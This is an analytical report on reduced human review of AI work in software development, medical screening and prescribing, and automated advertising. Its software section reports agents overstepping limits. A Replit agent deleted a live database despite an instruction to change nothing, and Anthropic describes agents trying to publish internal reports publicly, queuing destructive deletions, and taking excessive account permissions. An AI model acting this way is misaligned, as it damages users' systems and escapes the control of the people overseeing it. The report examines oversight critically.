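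*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou, found that developers working alone handled 88.7% of agents' pull requests, usually both reading and changing the code. Raida told Help Net Security (*Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*) that projects merged 81.2% of the changes handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several. These similar rates don't mean a second reader is useless, because groups mostly handled repairs while lone developers mostly handled new features, and the study didn't follow the code after merging.

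### Do reviewers become less careful?

A change can have a reviewer who barely looks at it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. In most reviews, the reviewer only leaves comments, without approving the change or asking for a new version. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Over roughly the same months, approval of human changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

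Yu and colleagues favor the explanation that people got used to approving agents' work and inspected it less. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents for good reasons would have approved more but inspected the work just as closely. That argument uses comments as a measure of effort, but reviewers mostly comment on problems, so if the code improved, they would write fewer even if they read every line. The companies behind the agents updated them during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality.

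Agarwal and colleagues see their trend as running the opposite way, but the two findings are compatible, because people may be reviewing a larger share of agents' changes while spending less effort on each. There is also some evidence that agents' code takes more work when people do engage with it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code.

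*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45% of the agent changes that only an AI had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Neglect probably explains more of this gap than strict AI reviewers do, because developers abandoned 35% of the AI-reviewed changes without finishing them.

### Code that passes its tests

Developers who skip human review usually rely on automated tests. In March 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published an experiment on how much these tests miss. METR asked four maintainers of well-known open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written the code. Most of the results concern changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

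The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke something else in the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

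The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All of them are now more than a year old, so a failure rate of one half may not apply to today's agents. METR also gave the models a single attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's objections. METR expects better instructions would have fixed many of the problems.

The finding that tests and maintainers check for different things should still hold after these models are replaced. A test can confirm that a program gives the right answer in the cases somebody thought of, but it can't easily show whether the next programmer will be able to understand the code. Skipping human review may therefore do little visible harm at first but gradually make the program harder to change.

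The maintainers approved 68% of the old human changes. If those changes were sound, as the projects' decision to merge them suggests, the maintainers had a false correction rate of about 32%. That figure probably overstates the rate in ordinary work, because they were judging old code without their usual automated tools, and they thought most of the rejected changes were nearly ready. But a team that requires human approval for everything can expect to send back some good work.

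### What developers say they do

Most commercial software is private, so surveys have to supply some of the evidence. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported on a November survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, of 377 engineers and engineering managers in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote, and 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

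CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey. Both headline figures suit its business, because a review bottleneck is a reason to automate review and an agent checking its own work is a reason to buy a separate reviewer. The company's interest doesn't make the answers false, but engineers who feel overwhelmed by review may also have been more likely to take part.

In the same survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. This fits the GitHub records from February, in which people took part in reviewing about 88% of merged agent changes. But 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-written code without following every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. An organization can therefore truthfully report that people review all its code even if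 few of them could explain it.

CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The software company StrongDM goes further and prohibits such review. Most firms are less deliberate. Only 14% of respondents said their organizations have clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and apply them consistently. Only 22% said their organizations track defects that reach customers, so most of the others would have trouble telling whether reviewing less had caused harm.

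Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents and identified four shortcuts:

- They treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did.
- They take passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd.
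- They trust the agent when they don't know the subject themselves.

The first shortcut may help explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans. Several of the developers put a lot of effort into agreeing on a plan so they could read less code later. This catches a bad approach early, but it fails if the agent departs from the plan. One participant also estimated that an agent's account of its own reasoning was confidently wrong about 10% of the time.

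Several participants recognized that relying on tests is reasonable only to the extent that the tests are good, and METR's results show that even good tests can miss problems. The last shortcut seems the most dangerous, because people check least where they are least able to spot an error. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit."

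Hardly any of the developers watched an agent while it worked. This counts somewhat against Anthropic's view that experienced users actively monitor their agents, although these developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The sample is narrow, since twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the tools are old, since the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Some participants were much stricter than the shortcuts suggest. One read and approved every line because colleagues would later rely on that person's knowledge of the code to make decisions.

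### Defects found later

The record of a pull request usually provides little information after the merge. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later changes that repaired a fault in an earlier one. They used an AI judge to confirm each repair, and a person who checked a sample of the confirmed repairs agreed with 90% of them.

Within 30 days, 3.7% of merged agent changes needed such a repair, compared with 2.3% of merged human changes. In projects with both kinds of change, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent changes, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.4. In about 70% of cases, the agent that made the faulty change also made the repair.

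Agents' code needed more repairs than people's, but over 95% of it needed none in the first month. The study compared agents with people, not reviewed code with unreviewed code, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of human review. Agents and people may also have worked on different kinds of task. Faults are repaired only if somebody notices them, so a security hole that nobody finds for a year would count as a success in this study. If people examine agents' code less closely after merging it, the true gap in faults could be larger.

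Records can omit reviews as well as defects. Two programmers may go through a change together and then merge it without writing anything on GitHub. A developer may also read an agent's code on their own computer before submitting it. Either would make the figures for unreviewed code too high.

The figures could also be too high or too low because researchers can count only the agент work they can identify. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of the files that set up servers and networks, counted 27,842 undisclosed ("silent") agent changes and 10,779 disclosed ones. Studies that rely on disclosure would miss most of this work or count it as human. Developers may also have a reason not to disclose that they used an agent. Compared with human changes in the same project, disclosed agent changes were 10 percentage points less likely to be merged, while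 silent ones were only 4 points less likely.

### Damage to live systems

Counts of pull requests also leave out the harm an agent can do before it submits anything. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite database erasures by an agent from Replit, a company whose service builds and runs its users' software. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin said publicly that the agent had deleted his project's live database after he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. He said it was also working on a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan without changing anything.

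Both measures limit what the agent can damage and do not add a human reviewer. Limiting the damage is probably the better remedy when one command can do the harm in seconds. Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was a kind of human control, but the system did not enforce it.

Anthropic has described three similar internal cases in which its automated check intervened in time. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent tried to shut down programs across about two thousand groups of running software and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account.

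A company promoting its automated check naturally picks examples where the check worked, and a careful person might also have refused all three actions. But reading the finished code would have come too late to stop any of them, because by then the report would have been public, the training jobs lost and the access granted.

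## Clinical trials and deployments: medicine with fewer human readers

Software records seldom show what harm a missing reviewer would have prevented, but medical records can do this better because a cancer missed in screening is usually found later. Medicine has also removed human readers to different degrees. Some programs have dropped one of the two radiologists who read each scan, while others let software give patients a result that no specialist has read.

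### One radiologist instead of two

European breast screening programs normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading.

In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score before anyone read it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that this score determined how many radiologists then read the mammogram: one if the risk was low or intermediate, and two if it was high. The software, which regulators in the United States and Europe had cleared, also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, but it could not decide by itself whether to call a woman back.

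An interim analysis found that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Giving every woman a single reader would have cut the workload by about half, so most women in the AI group must have had only one reader.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
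|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which the readers had missed. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but this could easily be due to chance, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed only to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, and they narrowly succeeded. According to the *Lancet* announcement that ecancer reprinted, AI "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%, but the trial did not establish a reduction.

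The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it is easy to misread. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have appeared in that time. Some may have been slow-growing tumors that would have caused trouble later or never, and chance differences between the groups may explain others. If AI-supported screening had found only 11 more cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 77%. Finding a slow-growing tumor early may still save a life, and data from the women's later screening rounds should help show how often it does.

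The trial also removed the second reader for most women while giving the remaining reader AI help, so the results don't show that a screening program could drop a radiologist and change nothing else. The trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists far more often than experienced ones, so a hospital with junior staff can't count on matching the Swedish results.

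Every participant in the trial had a human reader, and Gommers told ecancer that the trial doesn't support replacing professionals with AI. The evidence on removing both readers comes from studies that compared AI readings with radiologists' without using the AI to make decisions. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* ran an AI on 249,402 Danish screenings from 2014 to 2018. At one setting, the AI flagged 1,292 of the 2,033 cancers, about the same as the first radiologist's 1,291 but fewer than the roughly 1,476 found by the full process with two readers.

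The AI and the first radiologist also found different cancers. The AI flagged 126 cancers that were discovered only after screening, compared with the radiologist's 39, but it missed more of the cancers that the screening program had found. Two readers are more useful when they miss different cancers, which favors pairing a person with an AI over using either alone.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a feasibility study with 115,973 cases, a later AI system was more sensitive than the radiologists' joint decision. It found 9.3 cancers per thousand women, against 7.5 for the first radiologist alone, but would have recalled 65 women per thousand for further tests instead of 55. A screening program that relied on the AI alone would have to decide whether finding about two more cancers per thousand women is worth ten more recalls,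 with no second opinion to filter those recalls.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's program has begun with more human reading than the Swedish trial but is meant to end with much less. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic's software then checks a pharmacy database, and a doctor takes over if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. Otherwise, the chatbot asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.

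The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It must pass a case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is complex or the guidelines don't cover it. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point.

State law doesn't normally let software prescribe, so the licensing division agreed not to enforce the relevant rules against Doctronic for 12 months, with one possible extension. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician who relies on the AI, never deals with the patient, and has no role in a renewal except as the named prescriber, so a doctor's name on a prescription doesn't show that a doctor considered it. Patients keep the right to sue.

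Federal law is a further complication because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the reporter whether they had asked for the FDA's permission.

#### What doctors' agreement can show

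Doctors review every renewal in two phases, beforehand for 250 patients and then afterwards for 1,000. After that, the agreement requires them to review only 5–10% each month. It lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the AI must reach before the next phase begins. Doctronic must report any harm to patients that it learns about, but it could easily never learn of a patient who ends up in a hospital elsewhere.

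The 91% agreement rate from the first five months covers only the renewals that the AI recommended. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

The first doctor withheld approval of a recommended renewal only when they wanted more information, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the AI's recommended renewals. This figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor reviewed only cases the first hadn't approved, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it.

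These doctors all worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the chatbot had collected, so if it failed to ask about a new ulcer, they would probably have missed the ulcer too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, says that an independent evaluation has begun. That evaluation will be much more informative if the evaluators consult patients or their full medical records instead of rereading the chats.

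The unnecessary referrals make it tempting to loosen the system. The state office says in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that it welcomes the caution and isn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. If it does, the doctors will have reviewed a more cautious system than the one that later works alone.

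The early numbers are also too small to rule out rare but dangerous renewals. If doctors found none among the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). If they found none among 1,250, it could still be as high as about 0.25%. About three months into the program, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also said that outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit to trick the system, and that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

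#### The medical bodies' objections

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the program's immediate suspension. The board complained in its letter that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

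The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the program was already safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. That review is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it doesn't justify the later phases, in which a doctor no longer reviews every decision.

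The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, raised the more precise objection in June that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't by itself establish safety. It asked for independent evidence on whether the AI misses significant problems or wrongly approves or refuses refills. It also warned that reviewers might trust the AI too much, a concern that the heart-sound trial supports. The College doesn't rule out autonomous renewals if the evidence is favorable, so the dispute is partly about who should produce that evidence and when.

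The state has since set up a working group with the board, but it has also kept approving AI programs. In October it approved the first program in which an AI issues initial prescriptions, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Under that program, Nolla Health will offer acne treatment from $4.99 a month, with three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new programs, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually run without human review.

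Letting an AI write a first prescription is a bigger step than letting it renew one. With a renewal, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, so the AI has to notice what has changed. With a first prescription, the AI also has to get the diagnosis right, and no earlier human decision limits its mistakes.

### Images that no specialist reads

Some systems already do narrow tasks without a specialist. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes in photographs that staff take at an ordinary doctor's office. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor to read, it gives no result.

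Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system before authorization in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics and compared the AI's answers with those of an independent center that graded more detailed images. The AI identified 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

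About one in eight patients with significant disease would therefore have gone home with a reassuring result. The test would be a poor substitute for yearly visits to an eye specialist, but a large improvement for a patient who never sees one. The trial was small, but its evidence is of a better kind than Utah's because an independent center supplied the right answers, so an error that both the AI and the patient's own doctor would have made still counted as an error.

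Chest X-rays are harder because they can show many different diseases. ChestLink, a system cleared in Europe in 2022, therefore reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran it on past X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients. The system left 99% of the abnormal X-rays to a radiologist, but it could have reported only 28% of the normal ones by itself, or about 8% of all X-rays. A hospital that wants to miss very few abnormalities may therefore save little reading time.

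### Denials signed in seconds

The clearest medical example of a review in name only comes from American health insurers. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) investigated the insurer Cigna for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's software compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses the company would pay for. When the two didn't match, the software sent the claim to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

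Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Even one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours, so the company would have needed many more doctors to give the claims a real review.

Cigna said that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that patients had already received the care. Even if this is true, a patient who gets an unexpected bill is worse off, and the doctor's signature suggests that somebody considered their case. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit by Cigna's customers to proceed.

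Laws that require a physician's review are meant to prevent such denials, but a doctor could satisfy a badly written law just by signing. Utah's agreement at least states openly that a named prescriber may have done nothing. Cigna's patients could not find out how long the doctor had spent on their claims until reporters obtained the company's records.

### Doctors' skill after AI arrives

Most of these arrangements still send difficult cases to doctors, so it matters whether doctors keep their skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months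 after.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 points to over 10. The 19 doctors had already learned the skill, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

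Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Critics pointed out that the centers performed more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in total compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If the AI helped at all, something else had probably changed, or the doctors had lost a lot of skill very quickly.

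A fairer comparison would include centers that hadn't yet adopted AI, measured over the same months. If detection fell there too, the cause would probably be the patients or the season. The result still gives hospitals a reason to measure unaided performance, since Bainbridge's argument about unpractised operators would lead us to expect this kind of decline.

### How to test a service with no reader

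Supervised programs like Utah's are good at finding common faults before they hurt anyone. If the chatbot regularly confused two drugs, the reviewing doctors would probably notice within weeks. But their review also limits what the program can measure, because when a doctor stops a bad renewal, nobody finds out whether the pharmacist would have stopped it too or whether the patient would have been harmed.

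Utah could find out by running a randomized trial. Once the state is willing to let renewals go out without review, it could have a doctor approve them first for a randomly chosen half of the patients, then compare hospital visits in the two groups. If serious harm affected one patient in a thousand with review and two in a thousand without it, the trial would need roughly 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Swedish trial had more than twice that number, but Utah's first two phases cover only 1,250 patients altogether. A system that does well on simulated cases, as Microsoft's diagnostic AI did, would need the same kind of test, because hospital visits can't be measured in simulated patients.

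Even a large trial can miss slow changes in the skills of the doctors who remain. The Swedish trial measured how radiologists performed with AI over one round of screening, so it could not show how well they would read unaided after ten years of using it. The Polish study did measure unaided work, but it had no comparison group. A hospital network could combine the two designs by introducing the AI at randomly chosen sites first and switching it off there on occasional days. Comparing doctors' results on those days with results at sites still waiting for the AI would show whether doctors were getting worse at working without it.

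## Company statements and press investigations: automated advertising

An online advertisement can be tested much faster than a medical service. The platform shows the ad to thousands of people and soon has a count of how many clicked. But the test requires publishing the ad, so a faulty one reaches the public before the results come in.

### From brief to screen

An advertisement on Facebook or Instagram starts with a brief, in which the business decides what to sell, what to promise and what counts as success. Someone creates the text and pictures, picks the audience and sets the budget. Meta, which runs both sites, then checks the ad against its rules. Each time a person opens the app, advertisers compete in an automatic auction for space on the screen.

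| Step | Who used to decide | What software can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | The business | Little, since the business still sets a goal and a price |
| Text and images | An agency or marketing staff, with the client's approval | Write, redraw, translate or replace the ad |
| Audience | The advertiser, by age, place or interest | Find likely buyers, treating the advertiser's choice as a hint |
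| Budget and placement | A media buyer | Divide the money between ads and sites |
| Platform approval | The platform's staff and software | Screen the ad and estimate the odds of fraud |
| Display | An automatic auction | The same, with clicks influencing what runs next |

The creative director, the client and the lawyer check the ad before it reaches the platform. If the platform's software then changes the ad, some viewers see a version those reviewers did not approve.

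Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants to automate measurement as well. In an interview quoted in MediaPost's *All AI TV Advertising Needs For Creative, Measurement*, he said a business would need no measurement "except to be able to read the results that we spit out." Meta would then both sell the ads and be the buyer's only source on how well they had worked.

### Meta's plan and what it has delivered

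Zuckerberg described Meta's end goal for automated advertising in Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg* (2025). A business would state its objective, say what a result was worth to it and connect a bank account, and Meta would do the rest. He said companies that already used a creative agency would probably keep it. For the others, Meta could make perhaps 4,000 versions of an ad and test which worked best.

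In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta aimed to fully automate the creation and targeting of ads by the end of 2026, according to exchange4media's *Meta aims to fully automate advertising with AI by 2026* (2025). A brand would supply a product picture and a budget, and AI would generate the whole ad, including any video. Verdict notes that the *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, so this was a reported aim and not a public promise.

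Meta automated ad buying first. By the third quarter of 2025, businesses could run sales, app and lead campaigns with automation from the start, according to the trade site PPC Land. These campaigns are part of a suite called Advantage+, which manages audience, placement and budget together. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta put the suite's revenue at over $75 billion a year, which is about a third of the company's advertising revenue at that quarter's pace.

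Automated creation came later. eMarketer's *Meta's AI push at Cannes Lions highlights social's automation race* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta introduced a tool that lets marketers create, test and launch campaigns in one place. Hutchinson's *Meta improves AI image generation tools for advertisers* (2026) reports that in July Meta followed it with an image model that, in the company's words, "understands complex creative briefs the way a designer would." By then, over 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI creative tools. That figure is weak evidence of how many ads run unread, because it could include a shop that had software reword one headline and read the result carefully.

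A small business could therefore hand over most of the work by late 2026. But in July Meta still described its creative tools as making more ads from an advertiser's existing content and instructions, which are more than a picture and a budget. Its head of global business, Nicola Mendelsohn, also told Digiday that agencies were "critical partners."

PPC Land (2026) found that nearly every major advertising platform released AI products around the Cannes Lions festival that June. Ashley Banks of the agency Iced Media told Glossy that Meta and TikTok often switch AI features on automatically, so advertisers who don't want them have to untick them.

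### Why the check looks expensive

A person would need about 67 hours to read 4,000 versions of an ad at one minute each. A dull version wastes very little money before the software drops it, so if dullness were the only risk, reading them all would be a poor use of time by the cost formula for review.

Advertisers can also estimate within days which version of an ad gets more clicks, where a creative director could only guess, but these estimates are less precise than they look. An advertiser would have to show each of two versions to about 43,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that 1.2% of viewers click one and 1% click the other. Doing that for 4,000 versions would take about 170 million views, so for most businesses the software must choose using much less data.

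Meta cites results as evidence that automation is profitable. Underneat, an Indian clothing brand, saw purchases rise by 13% after it adopted Advantage+. Meta chose that example, and the features it lists select the audience, placement and budget, so the gain doesn't show whether a business should let AI write its ads. Meta also cites an average return of $4.13 for each dollar spent, across more than a million campaigns. As PPC Land points out, that average includes campaigns that did far better and far worse. It also doesn't show how the same campaigns would have done if people had run them.

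BLB&G's *Initial Complaint (Meta Scam Advertisements)* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against Meta, alleges that the company's creative tools can make ads more deceptive. It cites a Reuters reporter who tried the tools and declined to post the results, judging them materially more misleading than the original drafts. This is one person's trial, described by lawyers arguing against Meta. But a false claim can raise clicks, and software that selects ads for clicks does not favor honest ones unless someone designs it to.

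Damage to a brand may appear only after the campaign has ended. eMarketer's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* cites a CivicScience survey in which over 30% of consumers, and 42% of those over 65, said that knowing an ad was AI-generated made them less likely to choose the brand. Survey answers are a weak guide to what people buy, but clicks also fell when researchers labelled AI-made ads as such.

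An ad can harm people who never see it. OECD's *Meta Platforms Ran Hundreds of AI-Generated Child Abuse Ads* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes more than 300 paid ads containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material that got past Meta's automated review in 2025 and 2026. Many promoted apps that make fake nude pictures. The ads reached over 29,000 users, or roughly 100 per ad. An ad with so few viewers barely affects total clicks, and the children it harms aren't among the customers whose behavior the advertiser measures.

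### Ads that nobody at the company approved

In the summer of 2025, the clothing brand Snag Tights began noticing odd changes to its ads. Its chief executive, Brie Read, told Marketing Brew that Meta's tools had altered the ads without the company's knowledge (*Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative*, 2026). Read's main worry was honesty, because if AI draws a handbag that doesn't exist and a customer buys it, the seller has in effect cheated the customer.

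Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (2026) summarizes Business Insider's reporting on the menswear brand True Classic. Meta replaced the brand's best-performing ad, which showed a young man in a fleece set, with an AI picture of a cheerful grandmother in an armchair. The AI picture ran for several days before customers alerted the company. True Classic's staff had already approved the original ad and had little reason to look again.

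Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody there had made. An account update had opted it into a generative AI feature, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*. *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how Meta's tools copied discounts from a shop's website into its ads, even though the shop had turned promotions off on the original ad. A separate setting elsewhere in Meta's software controlled the copying. The shop must then either honor an offer it didn't mean to advertise or disappoint the customer.

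Meta told Marketing Brew that advertisers can opt out of AI creative testing at any time and that the tests use a small share of ad views. It declined to comment on the record about the individual cases. Some agencies have found opting out harder than Meta describes. Meghan Kelly of Formada Social wrote that the features turned back on when the agency duplicated approved ads. Susan Harangi of Edge Marketing said in *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026) that Meta could apply new features to ads an agency had built and launched before those features existed.

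The advertiser now has what Baum and Laux call a switch instead of a gate, but it can't decide whether to stop a changed ad if it doesn't know that the software changed it.

How often this happens is unclear. Banks, whose agency is an official partner of Meta and TikTok, had seen no other AI-generated ads go out without the advertiser's consent. The known cases come from brands and agencies that complained publicly, so they exclude alterations that worked well or that nobody noticed. An accurate count would require Meta's records.

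Meta's advertising revenue rose 26% in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), so few advertisers can have left over the edits. This doesn't show that advertisers approve of the edits, since they may be tolerating them to reach Meta's audience.

Meta's new terms for advertisers took effect on October 30, 2026. According to Adweek's reading, reported by Rijo (2026) in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, they make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI features create or change, including features that Meta itself turns on. Rijo couldn't open the preview of the new terms to check the quotations. Under the earlier wording that Adweek quoted, advertisers were responsible only if they chose to use the AI tools. A business can now be responsible for an edit it never requested and may not have seen.

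Meta has been more cautious in its own engineering. Three of its engineers wrote in October that one of the company's AI agents had worked in demonstrations but began "hallucinating" in real use. They replaced it with 14 narrow agents under a fixed set of rules, and only one of the seven steps now relies on a language model's reasoning. About two thirds of the new system's changes need no significant human editing, which implies that people still correct the rest. Different software edits the ads, so this figure isn't an error rate for those edits.

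### Fraud and the platform's own check

The platform's approval is the last check before an ad runs, and the only one when the advertiser is dishonest. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints two late-2025 investigations of that check, based on internal Meta documents. People may have written many of the ads, so the investigations mainly concern the automated review.

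According to the first, Meta estimated in December 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Much of the fraud came from advertisers that its warning systems had already flagged. But Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for ads, to deter them.

If the software's estimates are accurate, nine in ten of the advertisers it rates as 90% likely to be fraudulent are frauds, yet every advertiser with that rating may keep advertising. When the only choice is between banning and doing nothing, a 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place. That weighting may suit Meta, which loses an honest customer's fees when it bans by mistake, but the fraudsters' victims would probably reject it. The higher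 charge reduces the problem. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said that tests after the charge was introduced showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

Meta's system shows people more of what they respond to, so someone who clicks on a scam ad is likely to see more scam ads.

Stone said the documents gave a selective and distorted view, and that Meta had removed over 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Outsiders can't use that total to work out what share of scam ads Meta catches, because it counts separate ads, while the 15 billion figure counts each time an ad is shown, which can be millions of times for one ad. They would need to know how many scam ads Meta missed, counted in the same way as those it removed.

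Adding human readers wouldn't necessarily have helped. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff reviewed them and concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, according to a Meta presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter."

A larger effort did seem to work against advertisers in China, who use Meta's platforms to reach foreigners. Scams, illegal gambling and other banned content accounted for about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from the country. After Meta set up an anti-fraud team, the share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered its closure. Because the team and the freeze ended at about the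 same time, the figures don't show how much each had helped.

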